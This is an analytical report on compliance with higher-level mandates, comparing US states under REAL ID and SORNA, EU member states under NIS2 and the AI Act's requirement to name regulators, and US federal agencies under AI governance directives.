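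After 2016 the remaining states complied quickly. DHS announced on 10 September 2020 that all 50 states were compliant with REAL ID, and Security Today's *All States Now Compliant Ahead of REAL ID Deadline* (2020) notes that most had become so in the previous four years. From 2008 to 2016, roughly 0.6% of the remaining states and territories complied each month. For the 26 or more states still non-compliant in 2016 to comply by September 2020, the monthly rate must have been about 7%.

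The most likely reason is that the penalty had begun to threaten ordinary travellers. DHS enforced the rule in stages, as it explained in the Federal Register (2019), starting with visitors to its own headquarters and then to other federal buildings. Few voters would have noticed these early stages. Enforcement reached airports last, in January 2018, for states that had neither complied nor obtained an extension. People had already become alarmed when DHS pressed the states in the autumn of 2015, and in New Mexico they swamped passport offices, fearing that their licences would no longer be accepted.

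DHS called the 2020 result "full compliance", although the Cato Institute had pointed out in 2015 that DHS was judging states against a shorter checklist than the law's. At least one large gap remained for years. The Identity Project's *California legislature agrees to upload driver’s licenses to national database* (2026) reports that California agreed only in June 2026, under pressure from DHS, to share its licence data through the network that connects the states. By then California had counted as compliant for about six years. The Identity Project, which campaigns against the Act, disputes that any federal law requires this sharing, because a private association of licensing agencies runs the network. The Act does not name the association, but it does require states to open their databases to one another.

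### REAL ID: how many people had the card

A state can meet the standard while most of its residents keep ordinary licences. TSA, the part of DHS that screens air passengers, gives the fullest official count in *Minimum Standards for Driver’s Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2025). In January 2024, 162.1 million of the 287.3 million cards in circulation were compliant.

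In 17 of the 56 states and territories, at least three quarters of cards complied with REAL ID, and in nine, less than a quarter did. In May 2025, Route Fifty's *REAL ID enforcement deadline looms for states* reported, from a CBS analysis, that 17% of cards complied in New Jersey and more than 90% in 12 states and Washington, DC.

Much of this variation comes from what each state offers. Florida and Texas issue only compliant cards, according to Biometric Update's *Twenty years later the REAL ID debate refuses to go away*, so almost everyone there gets one at renewal. Residents of other states can choose a noncompliant card, and many already have a passport. DHS first assumed that everyone would want a compliant card, then assumed 75% in its 2008 rule.

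Administrative capacity also matters. Newsroom America's *REAL ID Wait Times in New Jersey Fall* (2026), which relays information from the governor's office, reports that the average wait for an appointment fell from 73 days in January 2026 to three days in November. The state had begun to accept electronic proof of address, which halved failed visits, and offered the service at seven more offices. It issued 750,000 compliant cards in that time.

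DHS forecast the share of cards that would be compliant by 7 May 2025, when federal agencies were to stop accepting non-compliant ones. Its forecasts were 61% to 66% if past growth continued and 70% if there was a rush before the deadline.

DHS based its forecast of a rush on a single past case. When the United States tightened its document rules for travel within the Western Hemisphere in 2007, the State Department received about 23% more passport applications than it had predicted. DHS assumed that the number of compliant cards would also grow by 23% in about a year. But the 23% referred to extra applications in one year, and DHS applied it to all the cards people already held. If DHS had raised the monthly growth rate by 23%, from 0.56% to about 0.69%, it would have forecast about 62%.

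The simple trend was more accurate. About 60% of cards complied in early 2025, on course to match the lowest forecast. A late rush may have pushed the share somewhat higher by May, since several states extended their office hours and Tennessee issued 2,000 compliant cards on one Saturday in April.

DHS does not appear to have published a national share since then, so its forecast of 65% to 74% for May 2026 can only be compared with figures from individual states:

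- Wisconsin reached nearly 72% in May 2026, according to WisDOT's *Wisconsin DMV continues helping residents obtain REAL ID* (2026).
- Massachusetts reached 62% in September 2025, by the count of the Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles (2025).
- In New York, more than half of eligible residents had a compliant card in May 2026, as Hartley (2026), in *Majority of New Yorkers now hold REAL IDs*, reported.
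- Oklahoma reached 50.7% in November 2025.

These figures are compatible with the forecast but don't confirm it, because states that announce their figures may not be typical. The denominators also differ, since New York counts eligible people and Oklahoma counts active cards. Oklahoma's announcement, in Ponca City Now's *REAL ID compliance exceeds 50% in Oklahoma*, led with more than 2.6 million compliant cards issued. Dividing that by the state's 3.48 million active cards would give 77%, but only 1.76 million of the compliant cards were still active.

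### What happened at the airports

DHS thought its repeated postponements of the date had led the public to expect another delay and feel no urgency. Instead of postponing again, it let each federal agency phase in enforcement, with full enforcement due by 5 May 2027. Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, who has long opposed the Act, told Governing that this looked like another extension.

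Harper had a point at first. On 7 May 2025 TSA only warned travellers without an acceptable card and sent some for extra screening, according to The Hill. At that time 81% of passengers were showing an acceptable document. In November 2025 TSA announced a paid identity check for travellers without one, and in February 2026 it reported that 95% to 99% of passengers had an acceptable document. The check costs $45 for ten days of travel, according to Biometric Update's *TSA says new ConfirmID system boosts REAL ID use at airports*.

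That is a large change in nine months, though the preceding year of warnings may explain some of it. The figure also differs from the share of licences that comply, because it counts passports as acceptable documents and leaves out people who never fly. Although the law bars TSA from accepting ordinary licences, TSA still lets people with only an ordinary licence fly if they pay $45.

### Sex-offender registers

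The Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act (SORNA) of 2006 tried to make state registers uniform. Members of Congress worried that offenders could move to states with lax rules, and that states could not easily pass records to one another. SORNA sets out who must register, for how long, how often they must report in person, and what information the public can see. States had until 27 July 2009 to comply, with up to two one-year extensions. A state that has not "substantially implemented" the law loses 10% of its Byrne JAG grant, the main federal grant for state and local criminal justice.

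The SMART Office, a small unit of the Justice Department, decides which states qualify by reviewing their laws and procedures.

| Date | Judged to have substantially implemented SORNA | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | None | GAO |
| September 2012 | 19 states and territories | GAO |
| June 2014 | 17 states and 3 territories | SMART Office |
| 2017 | 18 states and 3 territories | Justice Department |
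| Early 2020 | 17 states | Harris and colleagues |
| 2024 | 18 states | SMART Office |

The first two rows come from GAO's *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act* (2013), an audit for Congress, and the next two from the SMART Office and the Justice Department (2017). The dip in 2020 comes from *States' SORNA Implementation Journeys* (Harris, Kras and colleagues, 2020), which examines ten states in detail. One state may have lost its status since the previous count.

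The penalty seems to have had little effect once it began. The Justice Department first cut grants in the 2012 financial year, according to *Byrne JAG Penalty Bills*, a guide from the NCJA, an association of state criminal justice agencies. By that September 19 states and territories had qualified, and one more had done so by June 2014. Over the next ten years the number of qualifying states rose by one. That is a net rate of about 0.03% of the remaining states a month, compared with 0.6% for REAL ID in its slow years. The earlier threat of losing grants may have led some of the first 19 to comply, since the last extension ran out in July 2011.

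### Which parts of SORNA states carry out

A state that fails the overall test has usually done a good deal of what SORNA requires. The SMART Office's *State and Territory Implementation Progress Check* (2025), dated 22 May, rates each state on 19 elements in five areas:

| Area | Examples of what the SMART Office checks |
|---|---|
| Offences and offenders covered | Certain juvenile offences; people convicted before the law |
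| Tracking people who disappear | Criminal penalty for failing to register; referral to police |
| Telling the public | Public website; email alerts when an offender moves nearby |
| Appearing in person | Reporting schedule set by the offence; 21 days' notice of foreign travel |
| Sharing information | Immediate notice to other jurisdictions and to the national police database |

States find some requirements for sex-offender registers much easier to meet than others. All 50 already had a register and a way to share information with the public by the end of the 1990s. In June 2014, 53 of the 56 states and territories were responding to requests on a federal portal that tracks offenders who move, although only 20 had passed the overall test. States tend to resist requirements that change who is punished and for how long, namely juvenile registration, retroactive application and reporting schedules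 based on the offence alone. Many states prefer to assess how likely each person is to reoffend.

The Wetterling Act of 1994 is an unusually good comparison because it also threatened states with the loss of 10% of the same justice funding. It required them to set up registers, and by the end of 1996 all 50 had one. Harris and colleagues point out that 26 states had registers before the law passed, and that it left most of the details to the states. Under the same penalty, uptake was complete for this loose rule and 36% for the later, detailed one. This fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that high compliance often means an undemanding rule. The tests of compliance also differ, since having a register is much easier than passing a federal review of its contents.

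Native American tribes did far better than states. By 2017, 121 had substantially implemented SORNA, perhaps four fifths of those that run registers. Many were building a system from nothing, so they had fewer existing laws to rewrite, and the SMART Office supplied free software. They also faced a stronger threat, because the Attorney General could transfer responsibility for SORNA on a tribe's land to the surrounding state if the tribe failed to implement it.

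### Why REAL ID reached every state and SORNA did not

When a state doesn't comply with REAL ID, the penalty falls on its residents, who can complain to their state legislators. When a state doesn't comply with SORNA, it loses part of a grant that few voters have heard of, and the Justice Department can return that money if the state spends it on implementing SORNA. REAL ID also imposed less on people who disliked it, because a state could comply and still let each resident choose an ordinary licence, whereas people on the sex-offender register have no such choice under SORNA.

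| Law | Penalty | Who feels it | What complying takes | States complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age | 5%, then 10%, of highway money | State road budgets | One new law | 50 of 50, 21 months after the first cut |
| REAL ID | Federal agencies refuse the state's licences | Residents, chiefly those who fly | New staff, equipment and records | 50 of 50, 12 years after the first deadline |
| SORNA | 10% of one justice grant | Police and court budgets | Changes to criminal law and to registers | 18 of 50, 15 years after the deadline |

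The cost of complying relative to the penalty explains the difference better than cost alone, because REAL ID was expensive too. California's licensing department created about 1,000 temporary full-time jobs to prepare for it. For SORNA, the Justice Policy Institute, a group critical of the law, estimated in 2008 that California would spend about $59 million in the first year to comply and lose about $2 million if it refused. The cost figure is rough because the group scaled it up from a Virginia estimate, but it would have to be nearly thirty times too high for compliance to be cheaper.

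Other small cuts to justice grants have a poor record too. Under the Prison Rape Elimination Act, nearly every state lost 5% of three grants in the 2014 to 2016 financial years, because the audits the Act relied on could not be finished before the penalties began. Congress then suspended most of the cuts. NCJA notes that the Justice Department can cut grants for failure to report deaths in custody but has never done so.

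State courts have been a more lasting obstacle for SORNA than for REAL ID. Legislatures that had banned participation in REAL ID could repeal their bans when the pressure grew, but they can't repeal a ruling on the state constitution. In 2011 Ohio's supreme court held that the state could not apply its SORNA law to people who had offended before it passed, and Pennsylvania's reached a similar result in 2017. SORNA requires the Attorney General to take such rulings into account, so a state may keep its official status while leaving out a required element.

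Court rulings can also undo compliance years later. The Justice Department had counted Michigan as implementing SORNA. In September 2026, after the state's supreme court ruled against applying 2021 amendments retroactively, Michigan police began removing tens of thousands of people from the register (Dailey, 2026, *Michigan State Police removes tens of thousands from sex offender registry*).

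## European Union states, cybersecurity law and AI regulators

Unlike the US Congress, the European Union can order its member states to pass laws, and the EU's top court can fine states that don't. Even so, at most four of the 27 states met the October 2024 deadline for NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, though as many as 23 had complied by July 2026. States have been slower to name regulators under the EU's AI Act. The deadline was August 2025, and only about ten states had clearly named theirs a year later.

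### Directives, regulations and the route to court

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country has to transpose it into national law. This takes time and can leave the rules slightly different in each country, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Eight Countries Face EU Action Over NIS2 Deadline Failings* points out. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly across the EU without transposition.

The AI Act still requires each state to name supervisory bodies, set penalties for companies that break the rules, and report on its regulators' funding and staff. The European Commission reminded governments of these duties in a letter. Many states need a new national law to carry them out, so this part of the regulation works much like a directive.

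The European Commission can open an infringement case over a directive or a regulation. It first sends a letter of formal notice, and the state usually has two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission may send a reasoned opinion, which sets out the breach and usually allows another two months. It may then refer the state to the Court of Justice. The Commission's *July infringements package* (2026) describes these steps both for states that transpose directives late and for states that breach regulations. The Commission chooses whether and when to take each step.

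States run a higher risk of a fine when they fail to transpose a directive. Under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can ask for financial penalties at the first referral if a state has not reported the national laws that transpose the directive. For most other breaches, the Commission can ask for penalties only if the state disobeys an earlier judgment. To seek a fine, it therefore needs one more judgment against a state that names no AI regulator than against a state that doesn't transpose NIS2.

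### The cybersecurity directive

NIS2 sets minimum security standards for hospitals, energy networks, transport operators, public administrations and other essential services. It replaced a 2016 directive that covered fewer sectors and that states had applied unevenly, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. States had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law.

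Six weeks after the NIS2 deadline, the Commission sent letters of formal notice to 23 states, which the European Commission's *The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2* (2024) lists. Only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania did not receive one, so at most 15% of states met the deadline. In May 2025 the Commission sent reasoned opinions to the 19 states that had still not finished. Fourteen months later, on 8 July 2026, it referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the court, as Law Society Gazette's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026) reports, and asked for a lump sum and daily penalties.

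| Date | States finished, of 27 | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | At most 4 | Letters to 23 states on 28 November |
| January 2025 | 6 | The Record |
| May 2025 | 8 | Reasoned opinions to 19 states |
| Later in 2025 | At most 19 | Infosecurity Magazine's list of eight late states |
| July 2026 | At most 23 | Referral of four states |

The figure for later in 2025 is the least reliable. Infosecurity Magazine's list leaves out Germany, whose law took effect only in December 2025, so more than eight states were probably still late. The July 2026 figure is based on the assumption that the Commission referred every state that had not finished. If it did, about 8% of the late states finished each month.

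Most states missed the October 2024 deadline, as the Commission's letters to 23 of them show, but some reports of the referral make the on-time rate look much higher. Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law* gives the deadline and then says that "most complied", which was true by July 2026 but not by the deadline. A forecaster who misread that sentence would put the on-time rate above 50%.

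The number of states that missed the NIS2 deadline was not unusual for a recent directive. The Commission sent letters to 26 states over renewable energy rules due in May 2025, according to Strategic Energy. Regulation Tomorrow reports that 22 states were late with bank capital rules due in January 2026. Letters also went to 21 states over rules on financial services sold by phone or online (Law Society Gazette, *EU unveils latest infringement package*, 2026) and to 18 over parts of the electricity market rules (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026).

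Across these four directives and NIS2, an average of 22 states (81%) were late when the Commission counted. That is worse than the 61.9% average shortfall for the seven newest single-market directives in December 2025. Selection may explain the difference, because a directive is more likely to make the news when most governments have missed its deadline.

States rarely pay the fines the Commission asks for. According to The Record, governments have usually passed the missing law during the court case, and the Commission has then withdrawn the case. Ireland expects to finish by the end of 2026, which would fit the pattern. The threat of a fine may still work, since it gives a government reason to act before the judgment. But nearly all the late states would have finished before any referral, so court cases can't directly explain most of the recovery. The Commission's letters and reasoned opinions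 may have helped, or the states may have needed another year.

These figures all measure formal compliance, but hospitals and water companies may not yet meet the new standards in practice. In a 2025 report cited by Infosecurity Magazine, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA put six sectors in a "risk zone", including health, gas and public administration. Electricity, telecoms and banking, where regulators had long been active, had the most mature cybersecurity.

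### Naming the AI regulators

The AI Act required every state to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are on sale, and can demand documents and fine companies. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that test certain high-risk systems before sale. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the state's single point of contact. The Commission has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and supervises them itself, so a missing national regulator matters less for them.

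*EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission was pressing governments to hurry in the last week of July 2025. By then most of them were already certain to be late. Based on a search of public documents, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that 21 states had not yet submitted an implementing law and 13 had announced no authorities. It describes plans in the other 14, but Bulgaria's came from a minor party and Germany's from a draft that predated a change of government.

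Counts of the states that have finished depend on what the counter requires.

| Date | Count, of 27 | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | 6 | Implementing law submitted | Pinto |
| March 2026 | 8 | Contact point on the Commission's list | Marcelin |
| 17 June 2026 | 9 | Both authorities named | Future of Life Institute |
| 17 June 2026 | 12 | Bill, announcement or one authority only | Future of Life Institute |
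| 17 June 2026 | 6 | No authority named | Future of Life Institute |

The March figure of eight comes from *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service. The European Commission's undated page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also lists eight, but marks three of them as awaiting a final national decision. It omits Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the AI Act, counts as complete. The Commission was still considering the notifications it had received when it published the list, so the list is probably out of date.

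Three of the nine complete states (Finland, Italy and Slovenia) passed laws that took effect only after the deadline, so at most six of 27 states (22%) were on time. That rate is similar to the one for NIS2, although naming a regulator seems a smaller task than writing a cybersecurity law.

States did better with another list the AI Act required. Each had to identify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities, by 2 November 2024, and all 27 had done so by June 2026. Those bodies already existed and had the relevant duties. The new AI regulators needed additional powers, staff and budgets, and several ministries might want to control them.

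Denmark shows how an entry marked complete can overstate progress. The Future of Life Institute counts it as complete because a law in force since 2 August 2025 named the Agency for Digital Government and two other bodies. A year later, the Danish digital ministry said it was still working to appoint supervisors, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Both accounts could be right if the 2025 law covered only some of the Act's rules, in which case Denmark had complied formally but not fully.

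The gap had practical consequences from 2 August 2026, when duties to label deepfakes and identify chatbots took effect. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. A Danish business group objected that the government had put off its own compliance until the next parliamentary year, which companies could not do.

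Germany joined the complete group on 29 July 2026, when its law took effect and put the Federal Network Agency in charge, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. That makes ten states, or nine without Denmark. The December 2026 total is probably somewhat higher, because Poland's lower house had passed its bill in June and other drafts were advancing, but nobody seems to have published a full count since. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that states compared their experience of market surveillance on 18 November at a meeting of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate.

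### Has the Commission taken anyone to court?

The Commission has said that it "may" open a case against a state that names no market surveillance authority. There were no public reports of such a case by early December 2026, 16 months after the deadline, although a letter of formal notice could be listed in the Commission's register of decisions and go largely unnoticed. For NIS2, the Commission sent letters of formal notice six weeks after the deadline.

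The nearest precedent, the EU's Deforestation Regulation, suggests a long wait before the Commission acts. The regulation, which aims to keep goods linked to forest clearance off the market, also required states to name authorities by 30 December 2023. The Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland in November 2026, nearly 35 months after that deadline, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria's only failure was not naming an authority for rubber. A similar delay would put the first AI Act letters in mid-2028.

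One case is weak evidence, and the Commission might well move faster on AI because the subject is more prominent. But it has waited longer to act on other regulations. In July 2026 it sent Portugal a letter about a fisheries database that a regulation had required by December 2013.

This difference in speed probably reflects how the Commission learns of a breach. States must report their national laws for each directive by a fixed date, so the Commission can easily spot missing reports and sends letters in batches. But officials have to read what each state has set up to judge whether a regulator exists and has the right powers.

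### Why states were late

Elections delayed legislation in at least two states. In Germany, a draft from before the 2025 federal election did not become law, and the new cabinet adopted its own version only on 10 February 2026. Denmark's government introduced a supervision bill, but it lapsed at the March 2026 election. The ministry planned to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year.

Austrian ministers spent a year arguing over who should be responsible, according to the opposition Green party (Grüne, 2026). The Greens have an interest in blaming the government, and they wanted the new regulator to grow out of an AI advice desk they had helped set up while in office. Still, the Future of Life Institute also found that Austria had named neither authority.

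Federal structure may add steps. Germany's law had to pass the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the regional governments, as TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* notes. In June 2026 none of the EU's three federal states (Austria, Belgium and Germany) was complete, compared with nine of the other 24. But with only three federal states, this result would arise by chance about 28% of the time. Belgium had transposed NIS2 on time, so federalism doesn't always cause delay.

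The legal route seems to have mattered more. Of the 12 partly complete states, at least eight had drafted legislation and were waiting for it to pass. Luxembourg's bill dated from December 2024. Ireland and Hungary, by contrast, named their authorities through government instruments. Ireland is a useful case because it was among the nine states to finish with the AI Act but among the last four with NIS2. It assigned 15 existing bodies to AI supervision by statutory instrument, which a minister can make without a new act of parliament. Its NIS2 law is a full bill that will also give the national cybersecurity centre a legal basis.

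Ireland's 15 bodies are also evidence against blaming complexity alone. Cyprus gave the whole job to one commissioner, and both countries finished.

Some states are late repeatedly. In April 2026 the Commission referred seven states to court over a related directive on the resilience of critical services, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission refers seven Member States to CJEU for failing to transpose*. Three of them, Spain, France and the Netherlands, were also among the four referred over NIS2. If lateness were random, three or more states would appear in both groups only about 4% of the time. But the two directives cover many of the same sectors, so the same ministries may have drafted both laws, and one delay could have caused the other.

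A state's record on NIS2 is a weaker predictor of its compliance with the AI Act. Of the four states that received no NIS2 letters, Italy and Lithuania had named both AI authorities by June 2026, while Belgium and Croatia had named neither. Seven of the other 23 states had named both. The rates are 50% and 30%, but a change in one state's status would move the first figure by 25 points.

The Record reports that officials blamed some of the NIS2 delays on a lack of legal clarity. In January 2026, when several states had still not transposed the directive, the Commission proposed amendments to clarify parts of it. The proposal may help companies, but it also gives late governments an excuse to wait, since a law passed now might soon need changing.

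### The omnibus and the moving deadline

The AI Act changed while states were still deciding who would enforce it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the Act, and the European Parliament adopted it in June 2026. According to Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says they only give Brussels more time.

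Most states had missed their own deadline months before the Commission proposed the omnibus, so the omnibus can't explain why they missed it. It could explain some of the later delay. Notifying authorities have little to do until the high-risk rules apply, so delaying their appointment now has smaller consequences. The proposal would also have moved some supervision from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office, including supervision of AI systems built into the largest online platforms, so a government drafting its law in early 2026 could not be sure how much work its regulator would have.

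Nobody appears to have measured these effects, but they may have been limited. The ban on certain AI practices already applied, and the labelling duties took effect in August 2026 despite the omnibus, so market surveillance authorities had rules to enforce. Germany finished its law about a month after the Parliament's vote, which suggests the extra time did not stop a state that had nearly finished.

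The longer-term risk is that governments and companies come to expect further postponements. American officials thought that repeated delays to REAL ID had led the public not to hurry, and the EU has now postponed the AI Act's main high-risk dates once. The Commission is still preparing for the new date, 2 December 2027. In November 2026 it published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must complete from then. Once the template is final, these users will have to send their results to their national market surveillance authority, but Austria and several other states did not yet have one in summer 2026.

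## US federal agencies and the rules on their own use of AI

US federal agencies have been slow to follow rules on their own use of AI, even though the president can dismiss the heads of federal departments, a power the EU lacks over national governments. In late 2022, Stanford researchers could confirm that the government had carried out only 27% of the tasks required by three early directives. In April 2026, five departments let a deadline for safeguards on their riskiest AI systems pass without posting any update.

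### Why agencies can ignore the White House

Federal agencies answer to the president, but Congress sets their budgets, and a presidential order on AI usually brings new work without new money. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, quote the Commerce Department's description of AI governance as "broadly unfunded". They also found that 65% of agencies did not specifically request AI money in their budget submissions for 2025.

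The president has less control over independent commissions, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, than over ordinary departments. A December 2020 executive order that required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses exempted these commissions, the military and the intelligence agencies.

Agencies also face little penalty for missing deadlines. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes the detailed rules and can press agencies to follow them, but the AI directives set no fine for lateness. Recent rules do require an agency to switch off a risky AI system that lacks safeguards, but the agency itself decides which systems count as risky and is responsible for switching them off.

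### What Stanford could verify in 2022

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined the 2020 order, a 2019 order on American leadership in AI and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They listed every instruction in the three texts, such as "shall publish" or "shall review", and counted 45 requirements. Between October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that the responsible body had met each one, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the text was ambiguous.

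The paper's abstract says that fewer than 40% of the requirements could be verified. The detailed results are lower.

| Directive | Requirements | Verified as done | Not done | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 2020 order | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |

The counts here come from the paper's percentages. Its text gives 11 verified requirements, but only 12 fits the other figures.

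The largest group is "unknown", and agencies may have met some or all of these requirements. For example, the 2020 order expected agencies to take part in committees that coordinate AI policy, and an agency could do that for years without leaving a public trace. The true compliance rate could be anywhere from 27%, if agencies met none of the unknown requirements, to 84%, if they met all of them. Only the seven failures are firm evidence of non-compliance, and four of those were tasks with deadlines in the Act, the only one of the directives that Congress passed.

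Inventories are easier to check, because the 2020 order required agencies to publish them by March 2022. Lawrence and colleagues started with 220 agencies that the order might cover and looked for each agency's inventory at the prescribed web address, through a search engine, on the agency's own site and in a government AI library.

| Agencies counted | Number | No inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All, with sub-agencies counted separately | 220 | 168 (76%) |
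| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Those known to use AI | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The paper's best-known finding, that nearly half of agencies published no inventory, refers to the 49 agencies in the last row. An earlier study had found AI in use at each of them, so they had no excuse for not publishing an inventory. The 76% figure is harder to interpret because the order did not specify whether an agency without AI had to file an empty inventory.

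Some agencies that did publish lists of their AI systems left out important ones. The Department of Homeland Security omitted the face recognition system that border officers use on travellers, although the system had its own public website. Compliance was even worse with a separate duty to publish plans for regulating AI. By November 2022, 18 months after the deadline, only five of 41 agencies (12%) had posted a plan, and the Energy Department had written "None" in every section of its plan.

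Lawrence and colleagues mostly blame a shortage of expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They add that agencies may discount an order they doubt will last. The 2020 order came out after President Trump had lost the election, so agencies had some reason to delay. After the first version of the study appeared in December 2022, at least eight more agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. Nearly all the late publishers were among the 24 large agencies over which OMB has extra financial authority, so pressure from OMB may have mattered as much as publicity from the study.

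### Two audits with opposite results

Two reports by GAO, Congress's audit office, reach conclusions that look contradictory. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed 23 large civilian agencies and found that ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Nine months later, *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that the government had "fully implemented" all 13 tasks GAO checked from President Biden's October 2023 executive order.

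The 2023 review covered duties that each agency had to carry out itself. All 23 agencies had responded to the requirement for an AI inventory. Three reported no AI, and only five of the other 20 inventories were complete and accurate. Some failures began with the central offices. The White House science office had never told agencies which of them had to write plans for regulating AI. OMB had not issued guidance that was due in October 2021, so agencies could not write the plans that depended on it. It issued the guidance in March 2024, about 29 months late.

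The 13 tasks in the second audit were much easier to finish. GAO chose them from the more than 100 in the order because they were due by the end of March 2024 and had clear deliverables. Six offices, most of them in or close to the White House, shared the tasks, and two tasks only required an office to "consider" something. The White House also followed up through a hiring task force that met every week at first and a new White House AI Council that met every four to six weeks.

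GAO could also see internal documents, including a meeting invitation that showed a council had convened. The Stanford researchers, who relied on public sources, would probably have marked some of the same tasks "unknown".

The 13 out of 13 figure also doesn't measure whether agencies met their deadlines, because GAO judged the tasks as they stood in June 2024. One of them, a framework for approving AI cloud services, was due in January and came out on 27 June. Government Executive's *Agencies have met all AI mandates for management and talent, watchdog says* (2024) notes that the White House had announced in January that agencies had met every 90-day requirement, which can't have included the finished framework. For another task, GAO accepted a draft update together with instructions that OMB had issued in early 2023, months before the order.

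Agencies' actions after GAO's 2023 review are a better guide to how they respond to criticism. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and many promised to act by a certain date. Agriculture, Commerce and Energy all chose December 2024 for at least one recommendation, and Interior chose dates up to January 2025. Agencies had carried out four of the 35 by August 2024, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same total for July 2025. The change of president in between may have given agencies a reason to stop, but most of the promised dates fell before the inauguration.

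### Chief AI officers and compliance plans

OMB's March 2024 memo required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer by 27 May and, by 24 September, to publish either a plan for complying with the memo or a statement that it used no AI the memo covered. Wang and colleagues checked 266 agencies on 20 October 2024, using public sources, and found that compliance varied greatly with agency size.

| Agencies | Number | Named a chief AI officer publicly | Published plan or statement on time | Published by 20 October |
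|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 24 largest | 24 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| Other independent agencies with 1,000 or more staff | 11 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| All the rest | 231 | 47 | Not reported | 25 |

Of the 35 large agencies, 63% issued their plans on time, and 86% had done so within four weeks of the deadline. Only 30% of all 266 agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, compared with 76% of parent agencies. Many of the agencies that had not named one are bureaus inside a department and probably relied on the department's officer, although most people read the memo as requiring each bureau to have its own. Some agencies may also have appointed an officer without announcing it.

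The same problem affects the figures for plans. Wang and colleagues count 173 bureaus that relied on their parent department's plan. If those plans cover them, 55 of 86 agencies (64%) complied, which implies that about half of the agencies outside the top 35 had complied.

Wang and colleagues contrast the 86% with the 12% of agencies that had published the earlier plans for regulating AI. Agencies had clearly improved, but by less than this comparison suggests. The 12% figure covers many small regulators, and nobody had told agencies whether they had to publish those plans. The 2024 memo specified which agencies had to act, set a deadline and came with a template.

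Most agencies met the requirement for a chief AI officer by giving the title to someone with another post, often the head of IT or data. Of the 80 officers, 71 held a second post, and only one came from outside government. Some officers defended this as practical, given the tight deadline and lack of money. Others at large agencies said the work needed a full-time person.

Of the 42 agencies that published a full plan, 37 mentioned an internal board to oversee AI. Only 14 said they had set up safeguards for generative AI, which produces text or images, and nine explained how the safeguards worked.

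### What survived the change of president

The strictest part of the 2024 memo took effect in December 2024. According to Just Security, agencies had to report which of their systems affected people's rights or safety, manage the risks, and stop using any system that did not meet the requirements. About seven weeks later, on 20 January 2025, President Trump rescinded the October 2023 order.

OMB's memo stayed in force after the order ended, until OMB replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memo kept much of the old system, including chief AI officers, compliance plans, yearly inventories and minimum safeguards for risky uses.

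| Rule | After January 2025 |
|---|---|
| October 2023 order | Rescinded |
| OMB memo of March 2024 | Replaced in April 2025 |
| 2019 and 2020 orders | Still in force |
| Yearly inventories of AI uses | Still required by a 2022 act of Congress |
| Safeguards for risky uses | Kept, with a narrower test and a new deadline of 3 April 2026 |

Trump had issued the 2019 and 2020 orders himself, and they stayed in force through Biden's presidency. The inventories had the firmest basis because Congress had required them by law. A duty set by Congress lasts, but agencies can still be slow to carry it out, as they were with the AI in Government Act.

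The new memo merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact". Previously, a system counted if it controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Its output must now be "the principal basis" for a decision, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). This makes it easier for an agency to argue that a system isn't covered, for example because an official also looks at the case.

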